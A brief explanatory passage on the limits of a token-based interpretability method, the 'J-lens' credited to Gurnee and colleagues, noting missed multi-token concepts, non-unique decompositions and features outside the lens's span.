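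Even then, the lenses would have converged on only a small part of the model's ontology. Each J-lens direction corresponds to a single token, so the basic method misses concepts that take several tokens to express, although Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions for some of these. There are also more tokens than dimensions, so an activation has no unique breakdown into J-lens directions unless researchers limit how many to use. Gurnee and colleagues call their own limit somewhat arbitrary. They also find that most of the model's features lie outside the space the lens covers. These features include much of the automatic processing that lets a model write fluently, and getting better at reading the words the model is ready to output would not necessarily reveal them.
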